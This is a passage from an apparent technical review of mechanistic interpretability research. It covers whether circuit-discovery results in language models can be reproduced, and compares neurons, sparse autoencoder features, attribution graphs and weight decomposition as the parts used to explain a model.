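The researchers then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. In the largest model, the edges common to all five retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M parameters. A disproportionate number of the edges common to all five come from two types of head known to work together in copying. Previous token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use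 that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1B, every head the researchers classified as an induction head was in this shared core.

They also patched the whole residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Patching between prompts in the same band worked better by at most 0.004. This test does not use the circuits, so errors in ACDC cannot explain the result.

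A third test is harder to interpret. The researchers describe adding edges found in only one condition to the strict core, and report that the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In every model, however, the reported gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, while elsewhere the researchers report that edges found in only one condition do almost nothing to close that gap. The test probably added all the edges missing from the strict core, including those shared by several bands. If so, it provides little evidence about the edges found in just one.

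The circuits are not fully interchangeable either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. If so, rare words need some edges that ACDC could drop when it was run only on common words.

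A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement produced similar results. Edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. However, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

### A control with two mechanisms

A test that finds no functional difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. The model must either find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy what came next, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

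Seven of the models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules relied on different parts of the network. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

They then ran the same search and transfer tests on these six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and were almost perfectly interchangeable. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes. A circuit tested on the other rule had an accuracy of 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

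The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use clearly separate parts of a small network. This does not show whether they would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts in a pretrained model.

### Differences too small to detect

The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage as small as 0.013 to 0.026 on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. The observed advantages were 0.016 to 0.029, and all five were statistically significant. Makou and colleagues attribute them to patching with activations from corrupted prompts, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead.

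That check is weak for the larger models. When the researchers used zeros, adding the extra edges to the strict core raised accuracy by at most 0.004 in the three largest models, so there was almost nothing to compare. When they used average activations, the advantages in those models were larger than before, at 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant. A small amount of real specialisation by word frequency therefore remains possible.

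ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all text positions at once, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would look identical. The models' predictions settle in later layers for rare words than for common ones, but this difference can exist within a single shared circuit.

### Keeping edges that the search rejected

Many studies test a circuit by keeping whole components. If a circuit includes one edge out of a head, the test keeps every edge out of that head, including those the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues tested the strict core this way, its accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, compared with between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the core's own edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the difference was 85 percentage points.

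An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect. But the 85-point inflation applies to a core that lacks most of the edges it needs. The full circuits in that model already score 0.88 on their own edges, so the more lenient test could add at most 12 points. The direction of the effect also varies between tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Miller and colleagues found that the score rose when they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads. A reported score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which edges were active.

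### Overlap thresholds and majority votes

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, together with the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and say the field needs to discuss the threshold.

In their own bootstrap experiments, only one of the eight combinations of model and task met the overlap threshold. This was subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which had a perfect overlap of 1.00, and nearly every version of the search returned a single edge for that task. A circuit that contained the whole network would also have an overlap of 1.00. The threshold is therefore informative only alongside the circuit's size, its error and the overlap expected by chance.

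The requirement for 100 resamples suits gradient methods, which are fast. The 75 ACDC searches on Pythia took about 736 hours of GPU time, or nearly ten hours each, so 100 resamples for one circuit would take about 1,000 hours. Makou and colleagues suggest running at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied a stricter version of this rule to protein language models, keeping only components found in at least four of five runs. In one model, 149 of 180 attention heads passed, though the choice of neurons was much less stable.

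Voting removes edges that were included by chance, but it can also remove interchangeable ones. Suppose a signal can take any of three routes and each run keeps one at random. Each route then appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote drops all three and the resulting circuit fails. Something like this may explain why the strict core did so badly in Pythia-1.4B. Researchers should test the circuit that the vote produces, because it can be unfaithful even when the individual circuits are faithful.

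### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn voting into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure deletes each example in the dataset with probability $p$, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if the runs provide strong statistical evidence that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the evidence is equally strong that its chance of exclusion exceeds $\tau$, it stays out. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. The guarantee covers up to

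$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples.

In the image experiments, the deletion rate $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95. Replacing one image can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it, so a component selected in more than 95% of runs must still be selected in more than 55%. Replacing two images could affect 64% of runs and overturn the majority, so $r$ is 1. For GPT-2 small, deletion rates of 0.95 and 0.99 gave values of $r$ from 8 to 59.

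The proof guarantees only that, within this limit, no certified component will go from being selected most of the time to being rejected most of the time. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit will not change at all. If a component's chance of selection falls from 95% to 60%, it is still selected most of the time but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so the procedure would abstain if run on the altered dataset.

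The language datasets had 100 training prompts, so a deletion rate of 0.99 leaves one prompt on average, and about 37% of the random subsets would be empty. The large values of $r$ therefore depend on searches that use almost no data and on how the procedure treats an empty set.

Certification made the circuits smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG needed 30%. On ImageNet, certified circuits in an image classifier scored 95%, uncertified ones 83%, and the full network 78%. But the researchers tested each image circuit only on images of its own category. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodile images, so a score above the full network's is not evidence of faithfulness.

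The guarantee applies to one search method with fixed settings. A component can be stable under changes to the dataset and still drop out under a different type of ablation. The guarantee also does not rule out a second circuit with different components that performs just as well. Unlike the bootstrap, it covers the worst case within its limit, including changes to the data that nobody has tried. It also takes little extra compute for methods that score each example separately. With the scores saved, 1,000 runs on an image classifier took about 2.4 times as long as one.

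### Hypothesis tests for a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, take a circuit as given and test whether it has the properties that researchers usually claim. They propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship to the original model's.
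- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge, which the test simulates by adding random paths to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six published circuits. The two in compiled transformers, whose correct circuits are known, passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for identifying indirect objects and predicting years failed every test. Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, or 50% from the year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

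Both GPT-2 circuits did much better on a more lenient test. They were more faithful than most random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, so their performance is not due to chance.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever they find no significant difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real difference. Since the tests evaluate one circuit at a time, two circuits with no edges in common could both pass.

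### Rules of inference

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that even with better measurements, researchers need explicit rules about what each kind of result supports. Drawing on neuroscience, they separate several claims that researchers often conflate. Information may be present in an activation without the network using it. An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. Even if researchers know what each component does, they may not know how the components depend on one another.

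Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden intervention also disturbs other regions downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Backup heads in GPT-2 can cause the opposite error by making an important head look dispensable.

The proposal has no new experiments or numerical thresholds, so it could not settle whether an overlap of 0.6 is acceptable. It would help researchers avoid inferring different mechanisms from different edges, which the Pythia results show to be unsafe. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation, whether neuron, head or circuit, as a hypothesis, and to look for whatever stays the same across conditions. In the Pythia models, many edges changed from run to run, but the previous token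 heads and induction heads kept reappearing. An explanation of copying based on those two types of head is therefore easier to reproduce than a list of edges.

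## A two-step question in small language models, and the choice of parts

The question "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" takes two steps to answer. The main character is Simba, and Scar killed Simba's father. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, uses a question like this to argue that single MLP neurons are good parts for an explanation. Removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, changed its answer from Scar to Simba. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

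The group clearly matters, but the change might not need all 18 neurons, and a different group might produce it too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

### All 4,096 subsets

Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", and put them to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models recalled nearly all the separate facts but combined them correctly only about half the time. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as France instead of Paris. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered well enough.

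The measure is the margin $m_0$, the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". To choose 12 neurons for a question, Yavuz estimated every neuron's effect from gradients and tested the 300 most promising ones individually. The group consists of the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Each intervention patched neurons with their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", to which Simba is the right answer. If patching a subset $S$ leaves a margin of $m(S)$, its effect is

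$$\Delta(S) = m_0 - m(S),$$

and the answer flips when $\Delta(S) > m_0$.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where patching 12 random neurons does | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

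On other questions the smallest sufficient subset ranged from one neuron to six. The whole group of 12 was never necessary.

Simple addition can produce non-overlapping subsets, so they are not necessarily rival mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 1.8, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be divided into three separate sets of four. If the margin is 3.2, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

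The results fit this pattern. The full group flipped the answer in 28 cases. Non-overlapping alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the comparison exploratory. The 28 cases also repeat many questions across models, so they are not independent. Adding up neurons' separate effects only approximates a subset's effect, which was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum.

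It is also unclear how much of the patch's effect comes from information about Simba. Since the intermediate answer is the models' usual mistake, anything that damages the second step could produce it. When Yavuz patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85 to 92%, nearly enough to flip the answer, so part of the effect is general disruption. The groups were closely tied to their own questions, however. The same subsets remained the most effective when Yavuz reworded a question, but on a different question the full group lowered the margin by only 9 to 18%.

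### Twelve neurons that know nothing about Paris

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying any relevant information. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm, and selected the 12 neurons that mattered most when set to zero. Zeroing them cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%.

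Yet replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions left the margin unchanged. The values barely varied between questions. Their typical size was 2.53 and their typical deviation from each neuron's own average was only 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changed its value about 20 times as much as swapping did. The margin depended on these neurons staying near their usual level, like a constant term in a formula, but Yavuz found no sign that they held anything specific to France or Paris.

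A random control cannot detect this problem, because random neurons are mostly unimportant for any question. Values from a similar question with a different answer are a better control. According to Yavuz, Goodfire has not said how it removed the 18 neurons or how it chose the size of the group, so it is hard to tell how much of the Lion King result would remain with the better control.

The study covers at most 11 two-step questions per model, in models less than a tenth the size of Goodfire's. It uses one random group per question and intervenes only at the last token of the prompt. A "smallest" subset is the smallest among 12 preselected neurons, so a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons and does not claim to refute the demonstration.

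### Whole components or single neurons

The circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia used whole attention heads and MLPs as their parts. Li and Subramani compared that choice with single MLP neurons on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the tenth of the parts with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit then consisted of the parts that they had kept for at least half of its prompts. With EAP-IG, the results were:

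| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of one prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 on average | Near zero for nearly every pair |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

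The component circuits are easy to reproduce but nearly useless for telling tasks apart, because removing the circuit for an unrelated task does about as much damage as removing the right one. The neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they leave out almost everything important on any particular prompt.

Both results are partly due to the size of the parts. An MLP contains thousands of neurons but counts as a single component, so two tasks, or two prompts for the same task, can share it while using different neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six task circuits were MLPs.

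Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy on the task. This is probably because these circuits contain only MLP neurons, while the best-known account of the task, in GPT-2 small, relies on attention heads.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

If important neurons change from prompt to prompt, the prompts may rely on different mechanisms. A standard search would hide this, because it averages each edge's score over the whole data set and returns one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a data set combines two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads where several objects are ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and has to name the object in a given box.

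They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges each time:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. About 28% of its edges are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The search has mostly combined two circuits, and the faithfulness score does not show this.

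This matters for ordinary research because a single task can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, and compared 136 pairs of circuits. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, an entity-binding circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

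The circuit search may have caused some of these failures. Rai and colleagues counted a drop in faithfulness only if it exceeded the variation between samples of test prompts, but they did not estimate how much the circuits would change if they repeated the search on new prompts for the same variant. Bootstrap tests on other models show that this change can be large. It is less likely to explain a drop as steep as the one from 0.93 to 0.27, especially since faithfulness fell steadily as the positions moved further apart.

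Edge overlap again predicted function poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores, then extracting a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by swapping circuits between groups.

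### The case for neurons

An advantage of using neurons as parts is that they come with the network, so everyone who studies it starts from the same list. Many researchers stopped using them as parts because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

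Cammarata thinks the field misread this evidence. After ordinary changes to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Earlier work had found almost none. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of these positive and negative sides had one main function, although the figure depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations are included.

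The response was mixed. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its MLPs. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted whether the neurons would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

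In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons are needed to predict text in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement.

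Readable neurons do not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. Researchers could therefore understand every neuron in a group and still have to choose between several groups that produce the same change, as in the two-step questions.

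### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who do accept superposition usually look for parts with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and most entries are zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions that the features add to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ while limiting the number of active features, through a penalty or by keeping only the $k$ strongest.

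Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so researchers can check whether a second run finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

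Larger SAEs agreed less across runs, and longer training made them agree more. Many of the unshared features had good written explanations, so another run would not necessarily find a feature that is understandable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its features should not be treated as a complete list of those the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30%, because these SAEs were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

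The features that rarely reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less harm to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in activity.

Together, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Imagine that one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features in the directions

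$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2).$$

Both sets span the whole space, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. At a cutoff of 0.7, none would count as shared. The space is reproducible even though the features are not, just as the data in the earlier example determined the product $AB$ but neither factor.

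Training several SAEs and keeping only the features that recur gives a more repeatable list. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and, after brief further training, reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard SAE. But recurrence does not show that the network learned to use those features. They note that earlier work found SAEs can yield plausible features even on transformers with random weights.

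Using smaller or more carefully chosen parts does not remove the trade-off seen with neurons either. Li and Subramani built circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, and these were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

### Attribution graphs

The 18 Lion King neurons came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a network influence one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later work builds on, which replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives. "Cross-layer" means a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

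The result is a replacement model built from features instead of neurons. It is an imperfect copy, and its most likely next token matches the original model's only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the method therefore adds an error term at each layer and token position. If an MLP's output along some direction is 10 and the features account for 8, the error term supplies the other 2. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run. The direct influence of one active feature $s$ on another feature $t$ is then simply

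$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them on that prompt.

Researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. The replacement model's output isn't evidence for the graph, because the error terms make it identical to the original model's output and would do so even if the features were meaningless.

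*Circuit Tracing* lists several limitations. Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another, which is the main step in some behaviours. Error terms influence the output but have no interpretation. Graphs leave out inactive features, even when it matters that a feature was suppressed. The graphs are also complicated, and a graph for one prompt may not describe the model's behaviour on others. Finally, the transcoder might reproduce an MLP's output by a different computation from the one the MLP performs.

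A transcoder learns its features in much the same way as an SAE, so retraining it would probably produce somewhat different features, and therefore a graph with different nodes. If the unstable features again mattered little, the main paths might stay the same. Comparing the predicted effects of interventions across several transcoders would test this better than comparing the features' names. Graphs built from neurons avoid this problem, but researchers still have to decide how to group the neurons.

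### Splitting the weights

Instead of looking for parts in the activations, parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* writes the whole set of a network's weights $W$ as a sum of components,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_C,$$

and trains the components to meet three demands. They must add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is simple if it has low rank, meaning that it reads and writes along few directions. It can include weights from several layers, so it can represent a mechanism that no single neuron or layer contains.

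The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stores more features than it has dimensions. Checking results against known mechanisms is a stronger test than comparing runs, since two runs can produce the same wrong answer, but it works only when researchers know the mechanisms in advance. The original method was also difficult to scale beyond toy networks. For a language model, researchers would have to train several decompositions from different starting points and compare them, as Paulo and Belrose did with SAEs.

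More than one decomposition may meet the three demands. If two components are always active together, adding any matrix $Q$ to one and subtracting it from the other leaves their sum unchanged. Only the demand for simplicity can then distinguish one division from another, and several divisions may be equally simple. An input that needs only one of the two components would help determine the division, much as a new experiment can separate two rates in a biological model. Like the reduction of biological models, parameter decomposition allows coordinated changes to many parameters, but it keeps all of the original weights and only divides them among components.

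In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead trained new language models to predict text while forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had few connections. They then pruned the models to find the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. For some of these smaller circuits, the researchers could describe the role of each part.

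Sparser models, which have fewer non-zero weights, perform worse at a given size, and the researchers found it difficult to keep the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit in a sparse model explains that model, but a dense model might do the same task in another way. The researchers reported only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

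Small circuits are easier to check, but they may not be unique. Sparsity did little to make circuits unique in the small Boolean networks discussed earlier, though the training there did not strictly limit the number of connections, so the result may not carry over. Pruning one sparse transformer many times from different starting points would show whether pruning finds the same circuit each time. Training more transformers from new starting weights would show whether training on the task tends to produce the same mechanism.
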